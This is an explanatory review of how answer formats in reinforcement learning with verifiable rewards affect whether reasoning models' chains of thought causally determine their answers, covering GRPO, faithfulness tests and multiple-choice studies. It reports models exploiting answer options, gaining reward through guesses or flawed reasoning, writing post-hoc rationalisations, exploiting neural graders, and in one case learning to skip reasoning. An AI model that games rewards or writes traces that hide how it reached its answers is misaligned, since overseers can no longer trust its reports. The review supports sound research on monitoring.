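# How the answer format in reinforcement learning affects whether a model's written reasoning drives its answers

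## How reasoning models are rewarded, and what it means for their reasoning to matter

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Developers make such models by further training a language model that already continues text well, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a question, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the answer.

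That leaves open how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer. People read reasoning traces to find mistakes, to decide whether to trust a result and to watch for misbehaviour, and all of these uses assume that the trace helped produce the answer. Whether it did might depend partly on the answer format. A model can pick the right one of four letters by luck, but it can almost never write a correct proof that way. A proof contains reasoning of its own, though, so the trace before it may contribute little.

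### The training loop

The company DeepSeek-AI gave a detailed account of one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model, which had learned only to predict text. A fixed instruction told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its answer between another. Each training step went like this:

1. The system drew 32 questions with known answers, from fields such as mathematics, programming and logic.
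2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, with some randomness so that they differed. One such response, trace and answer together, is a *rollout*.
3. A program checked each answer. In mathematics it compared the final boxed result with the reference; in programming it ran the submitted code on test cases.
4. An update raised the probability of the rollouts that scored above the average for their own question, and lowered the probability of the others.

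The usual name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a rule or a program sets the reward. A reward that depends only on the final answer and ignores the trace is an *outcome reward*. Over 10,400 steps DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer without anyone asking for length. The reward did have one other component, a bonus for using the tags, but that covers the container and not the contents. (DeepSeek-R1, the company's more polished follow-up, also earned reward for keeping its trace in one language, so its traces did come under some direct pressure.)

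The comparison in step 4 follows a formula from an earlier paper by the same company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. If the $G$ rollouts for a question have rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then a rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every rollout equals the average and the question teaches nothing. If only one is right, that one gets +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method: dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions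 where nearly all the answers agree in being right or wrong. For the matter at hand, the awkward consequence is that a lone success on a hard question gets the largest push of all, whether it came from insight or from luck. The formula remains in use with the same 0/1 rewards, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

### How credit reaches the trace

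A rollout is a long string of tokens (words or pieces of words). With an outcome reward, the formula gives one number for the whole rollout, and GRPO assigns that number to every token. If the final answer was right, a useful step, a wrong step and a remark that doesn't help all get +1.73.

Developers can instead score each reasoning step, which is called process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a second model as the grader, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow it, and it did better than outcome supervision in that comparison. DeepSeek-AI still left neural graders out of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining the graders takes a lot of resources. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) also attributes the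 rarity of direct rewards for reasoning traces to practical difficulties.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) also argues that leaving the individual steps unscored can help a model learn. It considers a half-finished trace with two possible next steps, one correct and one containing an error. Conventional step-by-step credit would penalise the error, but a model that takes the wrong step, notices and recovers has practised a useful skill. Rewarding only the final answer lets the model keep that habit, because any trace that leads to a correct answer counts as good.

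A little algebra shows what such a standard leaves out. Write $q$ for the question, $z$ for the trace, $a$ for the answer and $\pi$ for the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. Ignoring some safeguards that limit the size of each update, a rollout with advantage $A$ moves the model's weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid q) \;+\; A\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid q, z)$$

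The left-hand term changes the probability of this trace, and the right-hand term changes the probability of this answer given the question and the trace. The model can raise the answer's probability by using $z$ or by using $q$ alone, and the reward is the same either way. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward, the log-probability of a reference answer. The split is even clearer there, because one term reinforces traces and the other is ordinary supervised training on the answer.

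If the model's answer to a question does not depend on its trace at all, the advantage carries no information about the trace, and the left-hand term averages to zero. Individual rollouts still make their traces more or less likely, but these effects cancel over many samples. So an outcome reward shapes the trace only to the extent that the answer already depends on it, though traces can also change because the same weights produce both trace and answer.

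Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a theorem that bears on the less extreme cases. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after a sound trace, $\beta$ the probability of a right answer after a flawed one, $p$ the share of traces that are sound, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages come out as

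$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training favours sound traces on average, even though nobody grades them. Wen and colleagues assume that it does, which is reasonable for most questions. The strength of the preference depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Anything that lets flawed traces end in right answers raises $\beta$ and weakens the preference. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and the preference disappears.

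### Five answer formats

The *answer format* is the form in which the model must give its answer to earn the reward. The examples below use five formats for the same problem, counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

| Format | The question | What earns the reward |
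|---|---|---|
| Option letter | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? (A) 41 (B) 47 (C) 53 (D) 60 | B |
| Yes/no | Are more than half of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or by 5? | No |
| Number | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? | 47 |
| Proof | Prove that exactly 47 whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. | An argument with no false or missing step |
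| Free text | Explain to a pupil how to count these numbers, and why 33 + 20 gives too many. | An explanation that a grader accepts |

Wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called *distractors*, and good ones match common errors. Option C, for example, is the total you get if you forget that 15, 30 and so on belong to both lists. The same mistake leads to "yes" in the yes/no version, so the model misses the reward there too, but only because the threshold happens to lie between 47 and 53.

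The method of checking depends on the answer format. A letter, a word or a number only needs to be compared with the reference. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a human or a model to grade it. Long free text is harder still to check, because a model would almost never reproduce a long reference answer word for word and earn a reward for an exact match. The Kimi Team trained a separate model to judge whether free-form answers match the reference. Computer programs, which the table leaves out, are long like proofs but easy to check mechanically, though test cases can miss errors.

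Changing the answer format also changes the question. Multiple choice gives the model a short list that contains the answer, the yes/no version asks for less information, and the proof version states the number 47 outright. An experiment that trains one model on multiple choice and another on proofs therefore compares much more than two formats, which is one reason clean evidence on the subject is scarce.

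### Four properties of a trace

"Does the reasoning matter?" can mean several things. *Causal reliance* is how much changing or cutting the trace changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is how well a reader can work out the answer from the trace alone. *Consistency* is whether the trace's conclusion matches the model's answer. *Disclosure* is whether the trace mentions an outside factor that is known to have changed the answer.

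Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express much of this in terms of information theory. In their framework, information can travel from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$ either through the trace $C$ or directly. A trace is sufficient if $H(A \mid C)$ is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains after reading the trace. It is necessary, their term for causal reliance, if perturbing it changes the answer. It is complete if $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that the prompt provides almost no information about the answer beyond what the trace provides. Completeness is closely related to disclosure, because it fails when a hint in the prompt sways the answer without leaving evidence in the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley describe the three properties as logically independent, and point out that necessity, unlike the other two, cannot be established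 by reading transcripts and requires intervening on the trace.

Suppose a model given the counting problem writes "33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5, 6 of both; 33 + 20 − 6 = 47" and answers 47. An experimenter changes the 6 to an 8, so that the working now ends at 45, but the model still answers 47. It also answers 47 when the experimenter deletes the working altogether. The original trace was sound, sufficient and consistent with the answer, but the answer did not depend on it. The usual explanation is *post-hoc rationalisation*, where the trace justifies an answer that the model had reached before writing.

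Another model writes "32 multiples of 3, 21 of 5, 6 of both; 32 + 21 − 6 = 47". The first two counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the answer is correct and earns full reward. If we correct only the 21 to 20, the model answers 46, and if we remove the trace, it answers 53. The trace therefore causes the answer despite containing two false statements. A sound trace, in turn, can have no effect on the answer, so soundness is separate from all four properties.

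A model can also rely on a trace that is not sufficient to lead a reader to its answer. Suppose the whole trace reads "count each list, then take away the overlap", and the model answers 47 with that line in place and 53 without it. The line changed the answer, but nobody could get 47 from it without seeing the question. A trace that reads "having counted carefully, I get 47" can look sufficient because it states the answer, but it gives a reader no reasoning to follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, guard against this by deleting the answer from the trace before they ask a second model what the trace implies. They measure causal importance and sufficiency separately because a model can produce a checkable argument that it does not use, or use one that is too vague to check.

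An outcome reward doesn't detect when a trace is inconsistent with the final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response from a model that reasons about images, in which the trace derives $X = -11$ but the final box contains 10. Since 10 matches the reference answer, an outcome reward would give full credit. A trace that contradicts the answer can still cause it, however. In the counting problem, a trace might list 33, 20 and the 6 shared numbers, then mistakenly end on "total 53", and the model might still answer 47 because it used the 6. Deleting the 6 would then change the answer to 53.

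Whether a trace discloses an influence is separate from whether the trace drives the answer. For example, adding the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is 53" to the prompt might change a model's answer from 47 to 53. The model might write "33 + 20 = 53" without mentioning the professor and still follow its own sum, so that changing the 20 to 21 yields 54. In that case, the professor's opinion affected the answer through the trace, even though the trace didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found real cases in which traces that never mention a hint carry part of its effect on the answer. Conversely, a model may write "I defer to the professor" and still answer 53 when an experimenter deletes that line.

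### How researchers test a trace

The basic tests of causal reliance come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. That a trace comes before the answer proves little, since, as they put it, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". So they tampered with traces and recorded what happened to the answers:

- Cut the trace short, after no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and make the model answer at once.
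- Put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
- Replace the trace with a row of dots, to find out whether the extra tokens help regardless of content.
- Reword the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact phrasing carries hidden information.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model trained on human feedback before RLVR became common. All eight test sets were multiple choice, but the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Answer format alone therefore cannot explain how much the model relied on its trace. They suggest that the model relied on its trace where it could not do the task without one. On the easiest science set it scored 96% with or without a trace, while on AQuA the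 trace raised its score from 28% to 43%. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reliance was the second highest of the eight even though the trace added only about one percentage point, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance.

Multiple-choice answers can also make the tests less sensitive. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the correct option was 7.2%. The experimenters inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, the reasoning then led to 6%, which was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%. If it had chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, the test would have recorded no effect because the answer was unchanged, even though the edit had changed the reasoning. With a free numerical answer, the 6% would have been visible.

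An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace in the original run. A person who adds up a bill on paper might have been able to do it in their head, and taking away the paper shows only that they could do without it. Cutting the trace or filling it with dots also gives the model text unlike anything in its training, which may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the trace's reasoning.

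Researchers measure sufficiency and consistency by reading the trace instead of altering it. For sufficiency, they give the trace to a second model and see what answer it infers. For consistency, a judge, usually another model, extracts the trace's conclusion and compares it with the answer given. To measure disclosure, researchers put a hint towards some answer into the prompt, keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava describe this standard method, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023) among others. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits it.

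### Three ways the answer format could matter

Answer format could matter partly because it affects how often guesses are rewarded. The *guessing rate* is the probability that a response without sound reasoning still counts as correct, and it directly affects Wen and colleagues' $\beta$. With four options, one blind guess in four earns the full reward. The Kimi Team dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its reinforcement learning on the grounds that a checker too easily passes a right answer, or an apparent proof, that rests on bad reasoning. Requiring numerical answers only partly prevents rewarded guesses. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without a training experiment to test it, that a reward for matching the final answer teaches models to try candidate answers and check them, because that always beats giving up and earns as much as a derivation.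 Such a search is a poor derivation, but if the model carries it out in the trace, the trace still causes the answer. A high guessing rate therefore threatens the soundness of the reasoning more directly than it threatens the answer's causal reliance on the trace.

A model may also be able to answer correctly without writing any reasoning. *Trace-free accuracy* is how often it is right when it must answer at once, and it can be high even when a random guess would almost never be right. Any current model knows the answer to "What is 12 × 12?", for example. Conversely, a model with no idea how to solve an olympiad problem still has a 25% chance of guessing the answer from four options. The Kimi Team screened its remaining general questions by making a model answer without a trace, and removed any question that it got right within eight tries. This removes both questions the model guessed and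 questions it could already answer, but doesn't show which were which. Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments isolate the second kind more directly. On tasks where traces ended up neither causally important nor sufficient, models trained without any trace learned about as well as models trained with traces. The answer format has some influence on trace-free accuracy, since a list of options can let a model recognise an answer that it could not have produced unaided, but much depends on the question and the model.

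Finally, the answer may be long enough to hold the reasoning itself. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can draw on the earlier part of the answer. An option letter leaves no room for working, but a proof that exactly 47 numbers qualify has to establish the 33, the 20 and the 6. A model that can do this while writing the proof can still produce it if someone deletes the trace. This is consistent with what Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed when they rewarded models for the log-probability of a reference answer. Traces became shorter at first in every setting, then recovered on mathematics problems with short answers and stayed very short where the answers were long. Their reward differs from a right-or-wrong check, so the length of the answer may not be the cause. If it is, low causal reliance on the trace would be less worrying, because the reader could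 find the reasoning in the answer.

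## Multiple choice: rewarded guesses and the use of the options

We can calculate how much rewarded guesses weaken training's preference for sound traces from Wen and colleagues' $\beta$, the probability of a right answer after a flawed trace.

With $p$ again the share of sound traces and $\alpha$ their chance of ending in the right answer, sound traces produce right answers at a rate of $p\alpha$ and flawed traces at a rate of $(1-p)\beta$. Among the rollouts that earn the reward, the share with a flawed trace is

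$$\frac{(1-p)\,\beta}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}$$

Suppose that 30% of a model's traces on some question are sound and that 95% of those end in the right answer. Suppose also that after a flawed trace the model guesses blindly, so that $\beta$ depends only on the answer format:

| Answer format | $\beta$ | Rewarded rollouts with a flawed trace | Average advantage, sound trace | Average advantage, flawed trace |
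|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.01 | 2% | +1.45 | −0.62 |
| Ten options | 0.10 | 20% | +1.24 | −0.53 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 38% | +0.98 | −0.42 |
| True/false | 0.50 | 55% | +0.65 | −0.28 |

With four options, for example, the average reward is 0.285 + 0.175 = 0.46 and the standard deviation is about 0.498, so a sound trace averages 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.498 ≈ 0.98. Training favours sound traces in every row, but less than half as strongly for true/false questions as for exact numbers. With four options, every right answer gets +1.08, whether the model worked it out or guessed, so the average for flawed traces understates how well lucky guesses do. Flawed traces average −0.42 only because three quarters of them end in a wrong answer and get −0.92.

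The difference is largest on questions the model cannot solve, where $p$ is zero. If the answer is an exact number and a guess succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no right answer, and those groups leave the model unchanged. With four options, 99% of groups contain at least one right answer, so nearly every group produces an update that rewards lucky guesses. These updates cancel on average, but they add noise because training uses a limited number of samples.

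All of this concerns whether the reasoning is sound, not whether the answer causally depends on it. The same algebra works for any division of rollouts into two groups, so in principle we could also use it to find out whether training favours rollouts whose answers depend on their traces. But we would need to know how often each group is right, and we can't get that from the guessing rate.

### The number and strength of the wrong options

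Real models rarely guess blindly. After a muddled trace, a model may still see that two of the options are absurd. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, therefore model $\beta$ as a mixture:

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's systematic preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term, while better distractors shrink $s$ because they match the answers that flawed reasoning produces.

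If $\lambda = 0.4$ and $s = 0.6$, $\beta$ is 0.46 with four options, far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and still 0.40 with ten. Lowering $s$ to 0.2 with four options reduces $\beta$ to 0.22, which is below chance. In the counting problem from the previous section, a model that forgets the overlap gets 53, finds it among the options and picks it. Without that option, the model might choose the nearest remaining number, 47, which is the right answer.

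To test the two terms separately, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by removing wrong answers at random. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on each version and tested each trained model on every number of options.

The number of options in training had less effect than the calculation above might suggest. Averaged over all five tests, Llama scored 63.1% after training on two options and 65.8% after training on ten, while Qwen scored 58.9% and 58.8%. It mattered more whether training and test had the same number of options. On two-option tests, Qwen scored 77.6% after training on two options and 68.7% after training on ten. On ten-option tests, Llama scored 52.4% after training on two and 58.6% after training on ten. Guo and colleagues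 suspect that the models overfit to the number of choices. If so, part of what a model learns from multiple choice is how to handle a list of a certain length, which doesn't help it answer open questions.

Flawed reasoning earned more reward when there were fewer options. A judge model labelled 400 pairs of responses, and people checked the labels. The rate of right answers with flawed reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If all of these answers had been blind guesses, and the share of flawed traces had stayed the same, the rate would have dropped fivefold. It dropped by a factor of about 2.5, which is consistent with $\beta$ having a part that doesn't depend on $n$. Accuracy hardly suffered because the tests were also multiple choice, so a model whose reasoning had stayed poor could still score well by luck.

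For distractor strength, the experimenters let a model answer each question eight times and counted how many of its wrong answers went to each distractor. Then they kept only one distractor per question, trained on the resulting two-option questions, and tested on ten options:

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own most tempting one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
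| The model's own least tempting one | 49.4% | 39.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors make even two-option training effective. The table better supports the narrower claim that weak distractors make training noticeably less effective, since the strongest distractor beats a random one by less than a point. Distractors that drew wrong answers from a different, larger model were no better than random ones.

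The damage may have two causes. Weak distractors allow flawed reasoning to earn rewards, as the mixture model predicts. They also make questions too easy. With the least tempting distractor, the share of questions that a model got right on every attempt rose quickly, and a model learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. Responses also got shorter, which Guo and colleagues interpret as the models skipping detailed reasoning. This is the study's closest evidence on whether the answers causally depend on the reasoning, but the researchers did not cut or edit any traces, and a short trace can still determine an answer.

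To remedy this, they rewrite the distractors. A generator model proposes a new wrong option, the model in training answers the question several times, and the new option replaces the weakest old one if the model picks it more often. After seven rounds on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11% in a sample of 200 annotated pairs. Average accuracy on five medical tests was 42.6% for Qwen and 51.9% for Llama, compared with 40.9% and 49.5% after training on the original questions.

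This procedure can produce "wrong" answers that are actually right, because a correct answer is the most tempting option. In a check of 5,000 questions, the generator proposed an equivalent of the correct answer for 222, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". A filter removed these before training. Any that it missed would have penalised correct reasoning.

The same experiment tested three ways of converting the questions to short-answer form. For Qwen, none of them beat training on the original multiple-choice questions, while for Llama they gained 1.0 to 1.5 points. However, four of the five tests used options, so models trained with options had the advantage of a familiar format. On PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, Llama did best after training on one of the short-answer versions.

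### Discounting answers that look lucky

Developers also see rewarded guesses outside controlled experiments. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. They saw it reach the correct option through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but did not measure how often.

One response is to leave the questions alone and give less credit to successes that look like luck. Multiple choice has an advantage here, since the rate of blind guessing is known: with $n$ options it is $1/n$. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it exceeds $1/n$. Nobody can observe the true rate, but a group of rollouts gives evidence about it. If $k$ out of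 $G$ rollouts are right, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, then the success rate $\mu$ follows a Beta distribution and

$$p_{\text{solvable}} = P\!\left(\mu > \tfrac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \mu \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+G-k)$$

They multiply every advantage by this probability. Their starting point is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For 16 rollouts on a four-option question, a right answer then gets the following:

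| Right answers out of 16 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | $p_{\text{solvable}}$ | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 57% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 89% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |

When only one sampled answer to a question is correct, GRPO gives that answer the largest push. It now gets almost none, and the largest push goes to questions that the model gets right somewhat more often than chance.

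Schumann and Riezler found evidence for this placement. They sampled 32 traces for each question in AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and used a judge model to identify which traces were sound. Questions with fewer right answers were less likely to have any sound traces, and the curve of $p_{\text{solvable}}$ followed the data closely. In another experiment they grouped questions by their number of right answers, drew 2,000 pairs of a question and a successful trace from each group, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set. Training on questions of intermediate difficulty improved the model most. Training on successful traces from the hardest questions helped less, as one would expect if many of those traces were flawed.

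They then trained Llama3 1B, a very small model, on AQuA with five options, and tested it on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other mathematics sets. "Sound" in the table means the share of right answers whose trace the judge accepted:

| | AQuA: right | AQuA: sound | MATH: right | MATH: sound | GSM8K: right | GSM8K: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 55.6% | 66.0% |
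| Dr. GRPO | 58.9% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 46.3% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| With the adjustment | 59.5% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 78.2% | 73.5% |

The adjustment raises soundness by one to four points. With ordinary training, more than a third of the right answers on AQuA still came from flawed traces, close to the 38% in the worked example. On MATH, ordinary training raised accuracy by 17 points, but the share of right answers with sound reasoning barely changed. Multiplying accuracy by that share gives a rough estimate that right answers with sound reasoning grew from about 21% to 29% of all responses, and those with flawed reasoning from about 24% to 34%. Schumann and Riezler trained no comparison model on open answers, so we can't tell from their results how much of this is due to the format.

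Their formula also has a limitation that follows from Guo and colleagues' mixture. It detects blind guessing but can't distinguish elimination from the ability to solve the question. A model that can always discard two of four options as obviously wrong and then guesses will be right half the time. If it gets eight of 16 answers right, the formula gives a 99% probability that the question is solvable, although no trace contains a solution.

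### What models do with the options

Whether elimination *is* a kind of ability is a point on which researchers disagree. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, treat it as a distortion. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks in several arrangements:

- the question alone, with a free-text answer;
- the question and its options together, then reasoning, then a letter;
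- the question alone, then reasoning, and only then the options and a letter;
- the options without the question.

They define exploitation as the accuracy that options add beyond luck. If $A_{\text{MC}}$ is a model's accuracy when it reasons with $k$ options in view and $A_{\text{FT}}$ its accuracy in free text, their measure comes to

$$E = A_{\text{MC}} - \left(A_{\text{FT}} + \frac{1-A_{\text{FT}}}{k}\right)$$

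The bracket is the score the model would get if it answered in free text and guessed at random among the options wherever it was wrong. With four options, a model that scores 60% in free text would get 70%. If it scores 90% when it can see the options, the 20 points above that count as exploitation.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options, and reasoning models tended to gain even more. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, because it scored 77% in free text and so could gain at most 23 points. Even after the allowance for guessing, nearly every model scored higher with options than in free text. Models sometimes worked out a slightly wrong value and picked the closest option, but this accounted for only about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap may also come from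 grading, because a program matched the free-text answers to a reference and could have rejected correct answers in unexpected wording.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. So the benefit of seeing the options seems to come largely from reasoning about them. This comparison works only for models that can choose a letter without further reasoning, which most reasoning models cannot do. The Qwen3 models can, because their reasoning can be switched off, and they lost more from having to reason before seeing the options than any non-reasoning model did.

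If a model does better because it can write about the options, its answers probably depend causally on that writing, even when the writing is a poor derivation. None of these comparisons alters a reasoning trace, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that using test-taking tricks and writing reasoning that doesn't affect the answer are separate problems.

Models also do better than chance without seeing the question. Every reasoning model that Raman and colleagues tested this way beat every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance. The advantage depended partly on the right answer being in the list. When "No other option is correct" was added to every list, and was the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions, the reasoning models' lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. They chose the new option 56% of the time and seemed to treat its presence as a sign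 that the other options were wrong. With the question visible, they chose it more cautiously. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose it in 58% of the cases where it was correct and chose a wrong option in the other 42%.

Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. Most models could exploit the options less in MMLU-Pro than in the older MMLU, which has four options per question, but reasoning models got more out of the MMLU-Pro options than non-reasoning models got out of the easier MMLU ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that better distractors more than halved the rewards for flawed reasoning, because the two studies measured different things. Guo and colleagues fitted the distractors to the errors of one small model and counted flawed traces. Raman and colleagues measured what the options gave away, using fixed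 distractors and much stronger models such as o3, which may not be misled by distractors that work on a 7-billion-parameter model.

The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* presented at ICML in 2026 also reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading sign of the mistake it made. Each strong distractor is meant to catch a particular error. If models often reach an option in some other way, a tempting distractor can still keep flawed reasoning from being rewarded, but it does not show what the flaw was.

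In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that success without the question is not always a defect. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone. Reasoning helped much less without the question. It raised accuracy significantly in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was included. Longer reasoning made little further difference.

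One researcher also labelled the strategies in 180 ARC traces from three models, and a second checked a sample. Some strategies were as shallow as critics fear. In one trace, the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or tried to reconstruct the missing question and answer it. When a model reconstructed the question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

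How much these labels show depends on whether the traces describe what the models did, and here the evidence is thinner. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- Models mostly kept the same answer when they were allowed to reason.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
- When the experimenters tampered with the options of 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

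The last two checks concern consistency and disclosure. The consistency check is harder to interpret, because post-hoc rationalisation would also leave the answer the same with or without a trace. None of the checks edits a trace to see whether the answer changes with it. Balepur and colleagues claim only that the traces are "soft evidence", and they acknowledge that some models may have seen the questions during training and so could be recalling a question rather than inferring it.

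Balepur and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini and two other models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. When the models had to answer immediately, they did about as well seeing only the options as they did seeing the question too. When they could reason first, having the question made a clear difference. The written reasoning seems to have made the models rely less on the options and more on the question. The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two ways, once to give the answer directly and once with GRPO and a reasoning trace. GRPO improved its scores on full questions more than its scores with only the options, so this small experiment gives no sign that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to exploit the options.

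Sometimes the question is clearly at fault. In one ARC item, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine as the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, it wrongly picked the glass bottle.

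### Removing multiple choice, or making more of it

Developers who build training sets have to decide what to do with multiple-choice questions, which are plentiful and easy to mark. The Kimi Team, as the previous section described, left them out. Guo and colleagues list other choices. Seed-Thinking-v1.5 also dropped multiple-choice questions or converted them to open ones. Nemotron-CrossThink converted the questions that made sense without options and discarded the rest. AlphaMed trained directly on medical multiple choice and reported gains. Med-RLVR did much the same, but its model learned to skip the reasoning and give the answer straight away, which is worse for anyone who wants to monitor the trace than a trace with mistakes.

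Many questions cannot be converted because they refer to their options ("Which of the following...") and make no sense without them. When Raman and colleagues used simple text rules to remove such questions from MMLU-Pro, 7,130 of 12,032 remained. A program still could not mark some of the remaining questions, such as a legal question whose answer consists of a verdict and a reason.

The Kimi Team's other filter deleted any question that a model got right within eight tries without writing a reasoning trace. This would have made little sense on multiple choice. A model guessing blindly on a four-option question picks the right letter at least once in eight tries with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%. On true/false questions the figure is 99.6%. The filter would have deleted nearly all of these questions, including the ones where reasoning was most needed. If a blind guess succeeds 1% of the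 time, the filter wrongly deletes only about 8%. So the developers had to remove the guessable formats before they could screen for questions that need no reasoning. Removing multiple choice mostly protects the soundness of traces, while screening out questions answerable without a trace protects causal reliance, because the model has to write something to succeed on the questions that remain.

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) took the opposite approach. They turned creative writing and other tasks that have no reference answer into multiple-choice questions so that they could use verifiable rewards. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model saw the prompt and both responses in random order, reasoned about them, and answered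 A or B, which a program could check.

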